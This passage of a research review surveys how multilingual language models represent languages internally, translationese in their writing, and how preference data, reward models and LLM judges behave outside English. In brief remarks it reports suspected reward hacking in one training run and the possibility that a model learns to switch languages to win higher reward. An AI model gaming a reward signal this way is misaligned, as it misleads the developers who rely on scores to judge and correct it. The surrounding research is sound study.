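The middle row is the most informative because *limone* was not the correct answer to either prompt. By layer 12, the copied vector already encoded the output language but not yet the word to translate, so the model must determine the two at different layers.

They then averaged the representations of "book" from several source languages and inserted the average where the model expected "lemon". Llama 2 translated better with the average than with a representation from one language. Six other models, including Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, behaved similarly. The average should have been a useless mixture if each language had its own separate representation, so this is good evidence against separate processing, at least for single words. It is weaker evidence against the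 idea that the model works through English words, because an average would also work if the model had first turned every word for "book" into English.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how features inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another. Features are patterns of activity that respond to something recognizable, such as smallness. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the shared part of the computation, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. However, they had to set the new features to six times their natural strength, so the traced features were probably only part of the mechanism.

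English was still, in effect, the default output. The shared features for largeness directly promoted the English words "large" and "big", while words in other languages depended more on additional language-specific features. This is more consistent with shared concepts that lie closer to English than with a hidden translation into English.

### Steering whole sentences

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that English plays a stronger role. They note that earlier experiments asked models for a single word, whereas people ask for whole sentences. They had four open models write 720 sentences each, then used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer.

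In a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared internally in English, but grammatical words such as *du* and *le* did not. This suggests that the models do not compose a complete English sentence and then translate it. The nouns and verbs could come from either English words or shared concepts, as the flower example shows. When the models wrote Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared internally was 71% for Gemma 2 27B, 69% for Mixtral 8x22B, 55% for Llama 3.1 70B and 41% for Aya 23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages.

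The second experiment was an intervention called steering. To push a model towards a topic, the researchers subtract the internal vector for one word from that for another and add the result while the model writes:

$$v = h(\text{love})-h(\text{hate}), \qquad h \leftarrow h+\gamma v .$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how strongly a vector steers the model. In tests with 72 target words, vectors from English sentences generally steered the models best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. For example, a vector from English sentences steered German text more effectively than one from German sentences.

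Schut and colleagues reason that if concepts were universal, vectors from every language should work equally well. The English vectors worked better, which is evidence against a perfectly neutral space, but Wendler and colleagues had already found a bias towards English. The difference may also arise because the models process English better and so represent its words more precisely. Other results from Schut and colleagues suggest that languages share representations. Blending the internal states for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch did not change accuracy much, though the models tended to answer in English.

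The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Together, the evidence suggests that models share concepts for nouns and verbs across languages, with a lean towards the main training language, but handle grammar and output in more language-specific ways. The main training language doesn't have to be English. Schut and colleagues cite research by Zhong and colleagues in which two models with more Japanese training centred on Japanese.

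The effect of model size is less clear. Schut and colleagues take their results to suggest that larger models keep languages more separate, but the Anthropic researchers found more shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Both comparisons involve only a few models, and the four that Schut and colleagues tested also differ in training data.

### Questions that lie close to their English versions

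These findings don't show whether representing a sentence further from its English translation makes answers worse. *MEXA*, the study of English-centric models, found that models score higher in languages whose sentences they represent close to the English translations. But these languages also tend to have more training text and better tokenization. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this problem by comparing individual questions within a language.

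Their index works on questions with a fixed set of possible answers. In their example, the model reads "I am a cat" and has to choose between "Meow!" and "Woof!". The French version offers *Miaou !* and *Ouaf !*. The researchers join the opening to each ending and record the model's vector for each combination. Let $e_i$ be the vector for the English text with ending $i$, and $f_i$ the vector for its French translation. The index is 1 if

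$$\cos(e_i,f_i)>\cos(e_i,f_j)\quad\text{for all } i\neq j,$$

and 0 otherwise. The cosine measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. The English cat that says "Meow!" therefore has to lie nearer to the French cat that says *Miaou !* than to the one that says *Ouaf !*, and the same must hold for the barking cat. The researchers use this comparison instead of the raw cosine because a model's vectors all point in roughly similar directions, so even unrelated sentences look alike.

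Because each question has only two endings, it can pass the basic test by luck. A stricter version also requires each ending and its translation to be closer to each other than the two different endings are within one language. For Hindi stories at one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9% of questions passed the basic test and 64.9% passed the stricter one. A third measure uses only the questions' openings and compares each one with all the others in the test.

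The researchers split the questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English by whether it also answered them correctly in the other language. Questions it answered correctly in both languages had higher values in 30 of 33 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. The 33 comparisons are also not independent, because they apply three overlapping measures to the same 11 sets of questions. The association is probably real, but the abstract overstates it with the phrase "strongly associated".

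Translation errors could produce the same association, since people translated the questions from English. If translation changed the meaning of a Thai question, it would lie further from the English original, and even a model that read Thai perfectly would get it wrong more often.

### Repairing wrong answers with English vectors

On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 723 of 900 questions correctly in English and 624 in Italian. It got 148 questions right in English but wrong in Italian. For each of these, Ravisankar and colleagues copied a vector from the English run into the Italian run and checked whether the model then picked the right letter.

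If the English vector already encodes the answer letter, copying it can correct a failure without transferring any understanding of the question. In the last layer, copying the final token's vector corrected nearly 100% of the failures for this reason. To control for this, the researchers copied vectors from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter.

The difference was clearest when the researchers copied the vector for the second-to-last token at layer 14. Copying it from the matching English question corrected 102 of the 148 failures (68.9%). Of those 102, 61 changed only with the matching question, and 41 also changed with an unrelated one. So in about two in five of all the failures, the correction depended on something about the content of the English question.

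This is much stronger evidence than the correlation. It fits the results of Romanou and colleagues, who found that poor reading accounted for nearly all the cases in which a Llama model of the same size answered a question correctly only in English. By the middle layers, the model's representation of the question is worse in the Italian run, and supplying a better one often corrects the answer.

The experiment does not show that the better representation has to come from English. The researchers only copied vectors from English, so a vector from a correctly answered Spanish question might have worked too. Judging by the figures, the model also got 49 questions right in Italian but wrong in English. Copying the Italian vectors into those English runs would test whether the source has to be English or whether a good representation from any language works.

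Several groups have tried to improve answers by shifting a model's representations towards English while it runs. Ravisankar and colleagues warn that this could erase local knowledge and inflate the model's confidence. The best commercial models already answer regional questions better in the original language, so the shift may harm their answers more.

### Word choice and sentence structure

In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of English influence in text that models generate. They chose 3,722 topics with Wikipedia entries in English, Chinese and French, had models describe each topic in all three languages, and compared the results with human writing.

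For vocabulary, they counted how often each word occurs and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the human frequencies $P$ and the model's frequencies $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The score is zero when the two sets of frequencies are identical. The grammar score compares sentence structures in a similar way. The first column in the table compares human texts with other human texts, so it shows roughly how low a score can be for natural text. All values are percentages.

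| | Human | Qwen 2 7B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, English | 23.1 | 25.3 | 23.3 | 26.8 |
| Vocabulary, French | 24.3 | 31.2 | 28.7 | 31.5 |
| Vocabulary, Chinese | 25.9 | 37.1 | 39.0 | 33.3 |
| Grammar, English | 3.5 | 13.7 | 13.6 | 16.8 |
| Grammar, French | 3.2 | 12.1 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| Grammar, Chinese | 2.9 | 20.7 | 17.3 | 10.3 |

The models' vocabulary differs more from human writing in French and Chinese than in English. This is true even of Qwen, which comes from a Chinese company. The results for grammar are mixed. Llama's sentence structures are closer to human ones in French and Chinese than in English, but the reverse would be more likely if English grammar were the main influence.

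These measures also show only that a text differs from human writing, not that it is closer to English. A model that overuses a few stock Chinese phrases would score badly even if its text didn't sound like English. Guo and colleagues also trained models to prefer human-written Chinese answers over artificially altered ones, and report more natural Chinese with no loss on general tests.

### Classifiers trained on human translations

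In an August 2026 study, Valentini and colleagues tested for translation more directly. They trained a separate classifier for each of five languages to distinguish original human writing from human translations. They used European Parliament speeches, in passages of about 2,000 tokens, for German, Spanish, Greek and English, and Wikipedia articles for Pashto. The training data included no machine-written text, so the classifiers could not learn the patterns of a particular model or translation program.

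Each classifier adds up weighted features of a passage:

$$s=b+\sum_k w_k x_k .$$

The features $x_k$ include how often each function word and certain sequences of parts of speech occur, and how long the sentences are. A positive $s$ means "translated". On unseen human text, the classifiers were more than 99% accurate in every language except Pashto, where accuracy was 87.5%.

The researchers then had two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, write comparable passages directly in each language. The German classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. In Spanish the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. The rates were lower in Greek and Pashto, and some English texts also received the label. The English texts can't have been translated from English, so part of the effect must come from something else, such as a general style of machine writing.

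The German word *auch* ("also") has a weight of −0.327 in the classifier, the largest in magnitude of any German feature, so frequent use makes the classifier more likely to label a text as original. *Äußerst* ("extremely") has a weight of +0.200, which favors the label "translated". The two models largely avoided *äußerst*, but they used *auch* at a rate closer to that of translations. Translators may use *auch* less because German speakers often add it where English has no corresponding word.

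Readers can notice an odd word, but they will hardly notice that a common word appears slightly too rarely. Suppose *auch* makes up 8 of every 1,000 words in original German and 5 in translations (invented figures). A 2,000-word passage would contain *auch* about 16 times if it was originally German and 10 times if it was translated, and a classifier can combine this difference with hundreds of similar ones. A 20-word sentence would contain it 0.16 or 0.10 times on average, so most sentences of either kind would not contain it at all.

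The study's small test with readers fits this. A native German speaker labelled none of Gemini's German sentences as translated and 37.5% of Llama's, almost the same as the classifier's rate for Llama. The Spanish reader labelled 28.6% of each model's sentences as translated. Both readers' explanations were mostly about unusual words or word combinations.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The sample had only 60 sentences per language, divided among several kinds of text, and the percentages match counts of three in eight and two in seven. The readers had also co-written the paper, and they judged single sentences while the classifier had whole passages. Valentini and colleagues suggest that preference training removes the features people notice and leaves the rest. That is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing models before and after preference training.

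### How far to trust the percentages

The effect was smaller on cleaner data. The European Parliament collection doesn't always identify a speaker's native language correctly, so the researchers repeated the German, Spanish and English tests with a version limited to confirmed native speakers. The new classifiers found little or no translationese in the models' English. They still labelled German texts as translated 18–26 percentage points more often than English ones, but the German rates must have been well below 60%.

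The new classifiers were also less sensitive. When Gemini translated human speeches into German, the original classifier labeled all of them as translations, while the new one labeled only 76% as translations. Some of the drop in the models' rates may therefore come from the weaker classifier, which was trained on less than half as much German text as the original.

A model's quirks can also affect the score. Llama used the Spanish article *el* less than half as often as Gemini or human writers. This made its text look more original, because the classifier treats frequent use of *el* as a sign of translation. Perhaps for this reason, the Spanish classifier detected less translationese when Llama wrote in English and Google Translate translated the result than when Llama wrote directly in Spanish, the opposite of what one would expect.

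The prompts may have raised the rates outside English. For the parliamentary texts, the models had to continue the first sentence of a speech in the same style. These sentences came from English speeches, and Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. Native speakers rewrote the instructions in German and Spanish, but the models apparently still had to continue a translated sentence.

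The results may also be out of date. Both models were about a year and a half old when the study appeared, and stronger ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash have since been released. It is fairly safe to conclude that these two models' German resembled translation more than their English did, but the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

### Internal English or translated training text

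Valentini and colleagues offer two explanations for the resemblance, either of which would make *auch* too rare. The models may work in something close to English and carry traces of it into their German, or they may have learned from large amounts of translated German and be reproducing it.

The results for Greek and Pashto could support the view that translationese comes from translated training text. If it came from internal dependence on English, a model with little Pashto text should depend more on English and produce more translationese, but it produced less. Valentini and colleagues suggest that translated text is rarer in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish. However, Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann point out that much of the web text in low-resource languages is translated, which would predict more translationese. The Pashto classifier is also the weakest, and some of the "original"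 Pashto articles used to train it may be translations. Each language has its own classifier, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean more natural writing.

*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of models as translators, provides stronger evidence that training text matters. Professional translators marked unnatural wording in the models' output, and on average it covered more than a fifth of the text in about half of the documents. One model, translating a German advertisement, wrote that amplifiers "wait with an authenticity". It had translated the stem of the verb *aufwarten* literally, as *warten* ("wait"), but *aufwarten* here means "offer".

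The models could write more naturally than they translated. Telling GPT-4 to produce a natural translation did not reliably help, but asking it to polish its own translation reduced the share of clearly unnatural documents from 43% to 25% in one comparison. This suggested that the models had learned to translate literally. The researchers also found that more than a third of 500 examples from a widely used tuning set were noticeably unnatural.

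They then tested this explanation by tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three versions of the data: the original translations, new translations by GPT-4, and the original translations after GPT-4 had polished them. Translators ranked the output of the Llama models from 1 (most natural) to 3.

| Direction | Original translations | New GPT-4 translations | Polished translations |
|---|---|---|---|
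| English to Chinese | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| German to English | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The polished data gave the best results in both directions. New translations by GPT-4 helped much less, so the benefit did not come simply from learning from a stronger model. Polishing also made translations from English into German, Russian, Czech and Icelandic more predictable to a language model, which Li and colleagues use as a sign of naturalness. Removing the least natural fifth of the examples also improved both naturalness and translation quality.

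The three Llama models began with the same parameters, so whatever role English played inside the starting model, the wording of the tuning data alone changed how natural the output was. Kunz's finding that Swedish output became less idiomatic after tuning on translated data is consistent with this. Li and colleagues did not test free writing, so their result may not apply to a model answering a German question in German, which has no foreign text to translate from. They also acknowledge that pretraining could contribute.

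### An experiment that would separate them

Valentini and colleagues propose studying models whose pretraining data is documented. But released models trained on more translated German may also have been trained on more English. A controlled experiment could keep the total amount of German fixed and vary the translated share separately from the amount of English.

| | All German text is original | Half of the German text is translated |
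|---|---|---|
| Little English | Baseline | Rises if translated text is the cause |
| Much English | Rises if internal English is the cause | Rises with either cause |

Each cell would be a model trained from scratch, and the outcome would be how often a classifier labels the model's free German writing as translated. All four models would need the same post-training, with no translations in it. If both causes contribute, the right-hand column and the bottom row should both show higher rates. Researchers could use the logit lens to check whether adding English makes English words more prominent in the middle layers. The native-text and translated-text Norwegian models in *MultiSynt/MT* already allow part of this comparison.

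A graded measure would be more useful here than a yes-or-no label, because small models may all sound somewhat translated. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, built one from two small language models. They tuned one on literal translations and the other on idiomatic translations of the same texts. For a source text $x$ and a translation $y$, the index is

$$T(y\mid x)=\log P_{\text{literal}}(y\mid x)-\log P_{\text{idiomatic}}(y\mid x).$$

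The index is positive when the first model assigns the translation a higher probability than the second does. Both models capture topic and genre equally well, so those influences should largely cancel out. On Chinese texts like those in its training data, the index distinguished literal from idiomatic translations with 95.8% accuracy. Without any training on German or French, it reached 79.0% for German and 82.3% for French. It correlated with human ratings of real translations at 0.418, which is high enough to be useful for comparing groups of texts but too low for judging a single text.

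The index needs a source text, so it can't currently score free writing. Liu and colleagues could in principle train the same pair of models without the source, but they would have to check the new version against human ratings.

A test that needs less compute would use an already trained model. Researchers could weaken the English-leaning part of its internal vectors while it writes German, and check whether *auch* becomes more common. If it did, and the text stayed coherent, that would be direct evidence that this part of the vectors affects the wording. If nothing changed, translated training text would become the more likely explanation, though the intervention might also have missed the relevant part of the vectors.

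## Studies of preference data, reward models and automated judges

Preference training requires judgements of answers, and hardly any human judgements exist outside a few large languages. Developers can translate English preferences, reuse a reward model trained in another language, treat English answers as the standard, or have a general-purpose model grade answers. All four methods can improve a model, but they also introduce errors that affect some topics and languages more than others, which an average score can hide.

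### From preferences to rewards

An item of preference data usually consists of a request $x$, an answer $y_w$ that someone preferred and an answer $y_l$ that they rejected. A reward model has to turn many such choices into a number for each answer. The usual link is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

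Training adjusts the rewards $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If two answers have equal rewards, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, its reward should be higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39.

Now suppose that a developer translates the data, and that translation reverses 10% of the preferences, for instance by dropping the "not" from a safety warning. The preferred answer then wins in

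$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$$

of cases, and the reward model learns a difference of $\log(0.74/0.26)$, or 1.05. The signal is a quarter weaker, but the better answer still gets the higher reward.

Real translation errors cluster by topic and language rather than occurring at random, because a translation system tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose all the reversals concern pesticides, which make up an eighth of the data, so that 80% of the pesticide preferences are wrong. The overall error rate is still 10%, but within this topic the better answer wins only 32% of the time, and the learned difference is −0.75. The reward model therefore scores the worse pesticide advice higher, although its average accuracy may look respectable.

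Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on a fixed set of pairs. It puts the following quantity in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

The model therefore learns to make preferred answers more probable, relative to its starting point, than rejected ones. Wrong preferences cause the same kind of damage as before.

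### How accurate reward models are outside English

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested 25 reward models and judges in 22 languages besides English. They machine-translated about 2,900 preference pairs from an English benchmark, and human reviewers removed pairs with several errors or with concepts specific to English. A model passes an item if it scores the preferred answer higher, so random guessing would score 50%.

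| Scorer | Type | Average (%) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted judge | 83.5 | 81.9, Persian | 85.2, French |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Trained reward model | 76.2 | 64.0, Hebrew | 79.8, Spanish |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Trained reward model | 70.5 | 60.5, Greek | 75.5, Portuguese |
| Tülu 2 13B | Model trained with DPO | 68.1 | 57.5, Persian | 73.6, German |

Prompted judges lost an average of 3 points compared with English, while the other two types lost more than 8. The losses also depended on the topic. URM's accuracy fell by 20.8 points on ordinary chat but only 6.6 on reasoning. Among the ten best scorers, accuracy on safety pairs fell by about 6 points on average.

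When Gureja and colleagues replaced the test's Google translations with those of a weaker system, scores fell by 1–3 points, so errors in Google's translations probably account for a little of this gap.

Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish also judged a sample of the translated pairs. At first they agreed with the original preferences 80–87% of the time. Most disagreements concerned safety requests in which the speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Agreement rose to 94–98% after the researchers refined the data and discussed these cases with them, so the higher figure is not an independent check. The disagreements also show that errors in preference data can be concentrated in one sensitive topic.

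Newer scorers do better on this benchmark. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a Skywork 8B reward model and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B outperform the original baselines. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that an 8B judge trained to be less sensitive to translationese gets the best result of any open-weight model.

Other benchmarks cover more languages. *mR3* (2025), a study of multilingual reward models, describes MM-Eval, which covers 18 languages in its main part and 122 in an additional part. For *MENLO* (2025), Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues collected 6,423 preference pairs in 47 language varieties, with people judging how native-like the answers were. Automated judges trained on these pairs could serve as reward models and improve another model's command of a language, but they still differed from human raters.

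### Using a reward model in another language

A developer with no preference data in Turkish could use a reward model trained on English preferences. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Reuse Your Rewards*, on summaries in six languages and open-ended dialogue in three. They used best-of-$n$ for both tasks, in which the model writes several answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. For summaries only, they also tried reinforcement learning.

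The method worked in nearly every combination. On summaries with best-of-$n$, the chosen outputs beat those of the unaligned model in 58.8% of comparisons, averaged over the 30 pairs of different languages. Translating the ratings first and training a new reward model on them gave 57.5%. A large Google model picked the winner in each comparison, but human raters confirmed the pattern for a few language pairs and in the best cases preferred the aligned model more than 70% of the time. English was most often the best source language.

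Sometimes a reward model trained in another language even worked better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model picks up accidental preferences for particular words, and that a model writing in another language can't exploit them. Their evidence is slight, since word counts explained 65% of the variation in rewards when a reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another.

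Instruction data transferred less easily. When the researchers replaced the summarization examples in the target language with translations from another language, the model became substantially worse. Translating the original examples into the other language and back did much less harm, so most of the loss came from a mismatch in the kind of text. The examples in one language might be news stories, while those in another were how-to articles. The gap shrank when all the examples came from how-to articles. Chen and colleagues' round-trip experiment supported the same conclusion.

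Summarisation is a favourable test because a good summary has much the same qualities in any language. Wu and colleagues expect judgements to differ more across languages on culturally specific tasks. The six languages they studied (English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese) also all have much more text available than Swahili.

### Preference training in many languages at once

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) asked in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* whether preference data in more languages helps. They started from Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model with instruction tuning in 23 languages but no preference training. For each translated request, the researchers machine-translated one Cohere model's English answer and had a second, more multilingual model answer directly in the request's language. A reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. The training data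 thus taught Aya to avoid translated-sounding text, although the translated answers also came from the less multilingual model.

The table shows each trained model's win rate against the original Aya minus its loss rate, in percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers.

| Training requests | DPO, 23 languages | On-policy, 23 languages | DPO, English | On-policy, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
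| 50,000 in English | 2.7 | 7.5 | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| 50,000 in 5 languages | 4.7 | 18.6 | 22.0 | 25.0 |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | 9.9 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 11.2 | 16.4 | 26.5 | 18.0 |

English preferences alone improved the other languages a little. With on-policy training, the five-language mix improved the 18 languages it left out by 19.4 points, while English-only training improved the 22 it left out by 7.3. Preference data in a few well-chosen languages may therefore be enough, at least for a model already trained on the others.

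Replacing English data did not clearly harm English performance when training was on-policy. The run on the 23-language mix used only about 2,200 English requests but had a better English result than the English-only run. With 200 test requests per language, a difference of seven points could easily be chance, so the averages over all languages are more reliable.

The largest on-policy run's answers got worse after half a pass through the data, and the table shows its results at their peak. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to exploit flaws in the reward model, which may be more flawed in some languages than in others. No people rated the answers in this study. The reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of rankings, so the training may partly have taught Aya to score well with this kind of judge.

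### Translated and human-written preferences in Russian

*SambaLingo* (Csaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) found no advantage for human-written preference data. The study adapted Llama 2 7B to Russian and then used DPO to train two versions, one on English preference pairs translated into Russian with Google Translate and the other on Russian conversations that volunteers had written and ranked for the OpenAssistant project. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on translations won 50.47% of the comparisons, practically a tie.

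Csaki and colleagues point out that the comparison was uncontrolled. The two datasets contain different questions and answers, with different variety and quality, and the researchers knew of no chat dataset with the same material in both forms. The translated set could have started with better answers and lost that advantage in translation. The researchers conclude only that human-written data is "not a silver bullet".

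The choice of judge is another problem. In Chen and colleagues' study of instruction data, native examples lost their advantage on native open questions when GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers. A judge that misses translationese would score the answers as tied even if Russian readers clearly preferred one. The *SambaLingo* team had native speakers check GPT-4's explanations, and they agreed that it understood the texts, but they checked only a few examples.

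The same study varied the amount of translated preference data while keeping the English data fixed. Models trained on one translated pair for every ten English pairs won 45.2% of comparisons in Hungarian, but only 35.0% in Arabic, against models trained on equal amounts of both. The claim in the paper's summary that alignment needs "minimal data from the target language" fits Hungarian much better than Arabic.

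### English answers as the standard

Another group of methods gets preferences without human raters by comparing a model's answers in other languages with its English answers. The table shows three of these methods applied to mathematics. The last column gives the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on school problems in ten languages.

| Method | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
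| No preference training | – | – | 58.8 |
| MAPO | Fits the English solution best, according to a translation model | Fits it worst | 60.2 |
| LIDR | The model's translation of its English answer | Its own answer in the language | 57.3 |
| CM-Align | Gives the same result as most of the English answers | Gives a different result | 65.1 |

In *MAPO*, She, Zou and colleagues (2024) have a model solve a problem once in English and several times in another language, such as Swahili. A translation model then calculates $P(\bar Y\mid Y)$, the probability of translating each Swahili solution $Y$ into the English solution $\bar Y$. Of two Swahili solutions, the one with the higher probability becomes the preferred one. On one test, training on these preferences raised a 7B mathematics model's average accuracy across languages from 41.2% to 57.4%, and its Swahili accuracy from 39.4% to 56.0%. On another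 test, the average rose only from 39.5% to 41.6%, and English accuracy fell from 52.0% to 45.6%. In stronger models, English accuracy also improved.

The method relies on the English solution being more reliable. If the English solution gives 12 as the number of sacks a farmer needs when the right answer is 15, training on the pair rewards the Swahili solution with the same mistake and penalizes the correct one.

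In *CM-Align*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the English reference more reliable by having the model write 30 English solutions and using the most common answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, this raised the share of correct references from 81% to 91%. Final accuracy came close to the 65.8% that the method reached with known correct answers as references. The remaining errors are unlikely to be random, since a majority vote fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

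All the figures in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran MAPO and LIDR themselves and left out the repeated rounds of training that had helped both. They also report that about 92% of CM-Align's pairs for this model combined a right answer with a wrong one, compared with 7% for MAPO and 20% for LIDR. This comparison favors CM-Align, which discards problems where all the answers agree. A pair of two correct answers also counts as a failure, although it does not teach the model a wrong result.

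LIDR always prefers translated answers, while the reward model in the study by Dang and colleagues nearly always rejected them. Each choice may make sense for different models. Translation helps if a model knows far more in English and can translate well, and hurts if its direct answers are already good. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, LIDR raised Llama 3.2 3B's win rate on open-ended English requests from 64.1% to 72.9%, but in Spanish the rate fell from 27.7% to 7.0%.

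Treating English as the standard is easiest to defend in mathematics, where the right result is the same in every language. For open-ended requests, CM-Align selects the answer closest in meaning to the English reference as the preferred one. For the question about storing maize, this would favour whatever product the English answers recommend, even if it is not sold in Kenya. It could also limit the strongest 2026 models, which answer regional questions better in the original language.

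For pairs whose two answers are in different languages, *CroCo* reports the best results when the request is in the language of the preferred answer. Putting the request in the language of the rejected answer made results worse in six of seven languages, by up to 4.7 points in French.

### Whether judges agree across languages

A judge can pick the better of two answers in every language and still grade the same answer differently in each. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models correct answers from five tasks, with the same answers in several languages. A consistent judge would give the same verdict each time. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa,

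$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of comparisons between languages in which the verdicts agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

The abstract gives an average kappa of about 0.3, but the published results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Kappa can be low even when a judge is rarely inconsistent. The raw agreement in the last column below follows from the other two figures.

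| Judge and task | Answers accepted (%) | Kappa | Raw agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7 | 0.14 | 96 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85.0 | 0.24 | 80 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6 | 0.54 | 79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, translations | 53.6 | 0.15 | 58 |

On summaries, GPT-3.5 gets a much lower kappa than GPT-4o, although its verdicts agree more often across languages. GPT-3.5 accepted nearly every answer, so its verdicts in two languages would agree 95% of the time by chance, and kappa measures only agreement beyond that. Llama's verdicts on translations are a real failure, since agreement of 58% is barely better than a coin toss. Every answer in the study was correct, so the study can't show whether judges catch wrong answers equally well in all languages.

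Agreement with English verdicts was generally higher for European languages than for Telugu or other languages with less text. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, but asking GPT-4o to explain its grade helped somewhat. A majority vote of three open models usually beat the least consistent of them, but beat the most consistent one on only two of the five tasks for yes-or-no verdicts. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports that the problem persists, with kappas of 0.20 to 0.55 for an untrained judge on six other datasets.

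### Higher scores for languages with less text

Scores also tend to be higher for lower-resource languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four prompted judges and four reward models score the same answers in 23 languages, using M-RewardBench and its English original. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, and English, French, Italian and Spanish the lowest, with a difference of about half a point on a five-point scale. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81.

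Tests like M-RewardBench can't detect this. If a reward model adds a bonus $b_L$ to every answer in language $L$, the bonus disappears from the comparison:

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+b_L\big)-\big(r(x,y_l)+b_L\big)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

It also cancels in on-policy training as long as the model writes all its answers to a request in one language, because the standardized score subtracts the answers' average score. If some answers are in Hindi and others in English, the Hindi ones get an undeserved advantage. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to switch languages for a higher reward, but they did not train one to test this. Samuel and colleagues cap the scores of English replies, which guards against switching to English.

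The bonus matters most when a developer uses one cut-off score to filter answers. With the cut-off at the median, the share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. With one reward model, 23% of the English answers to safety requests passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although the model scored the better answer higher 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. When a request asked why free speech leads to hate speech, an answer that accepted this premise scored −4.51 in English and was filtered out, while the Ukrainian version scored +3.57 and passed.

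The pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1-mini, with gaps of up to 20 points, and in Qwen3-32B, with gaps of up to 33. Both models are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in current judges is uncertain.

The researchers' main explanation is that a reward model gives text higher scores when it is more uncertain about what good text looks like. Languages in which the answers were less predictable to the models did get higher scores. Within a single language, however, less predictable chat answers tended to score lower, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. Translation may also contribute. The paper describes the benchmark as professionally translated by people, but the benchmark's creators used Google Translate and human filtering. Translation errors should normally lower scores, though a clumsy translation could also make a bad answer's flaws harder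 to detect.

Correcting each language's scores by a fixed amount removed an average of 61% of the difference in pass rates. The rest remained because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others and the bonus varies from one answer to the next.

Few researchers check their judges this closely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers that mention automated judges. Only 33 used them in several languages or in a low-resource one, and just one of those combined the verdicts of different judges. The survey warns that researchers often rely on judges after confirming their agreement with human raters in only a few languages.

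## Audits of refusals, tone and values in released models

In 2023, several research groups found that chat models refused harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages than in English. An obvious possible cause is that safety training centres on English. According to Mustafa and Wu, much of the data and testing used for safety alignment still comes from English-language settings, while pretraining gives models abilities in many more languages.

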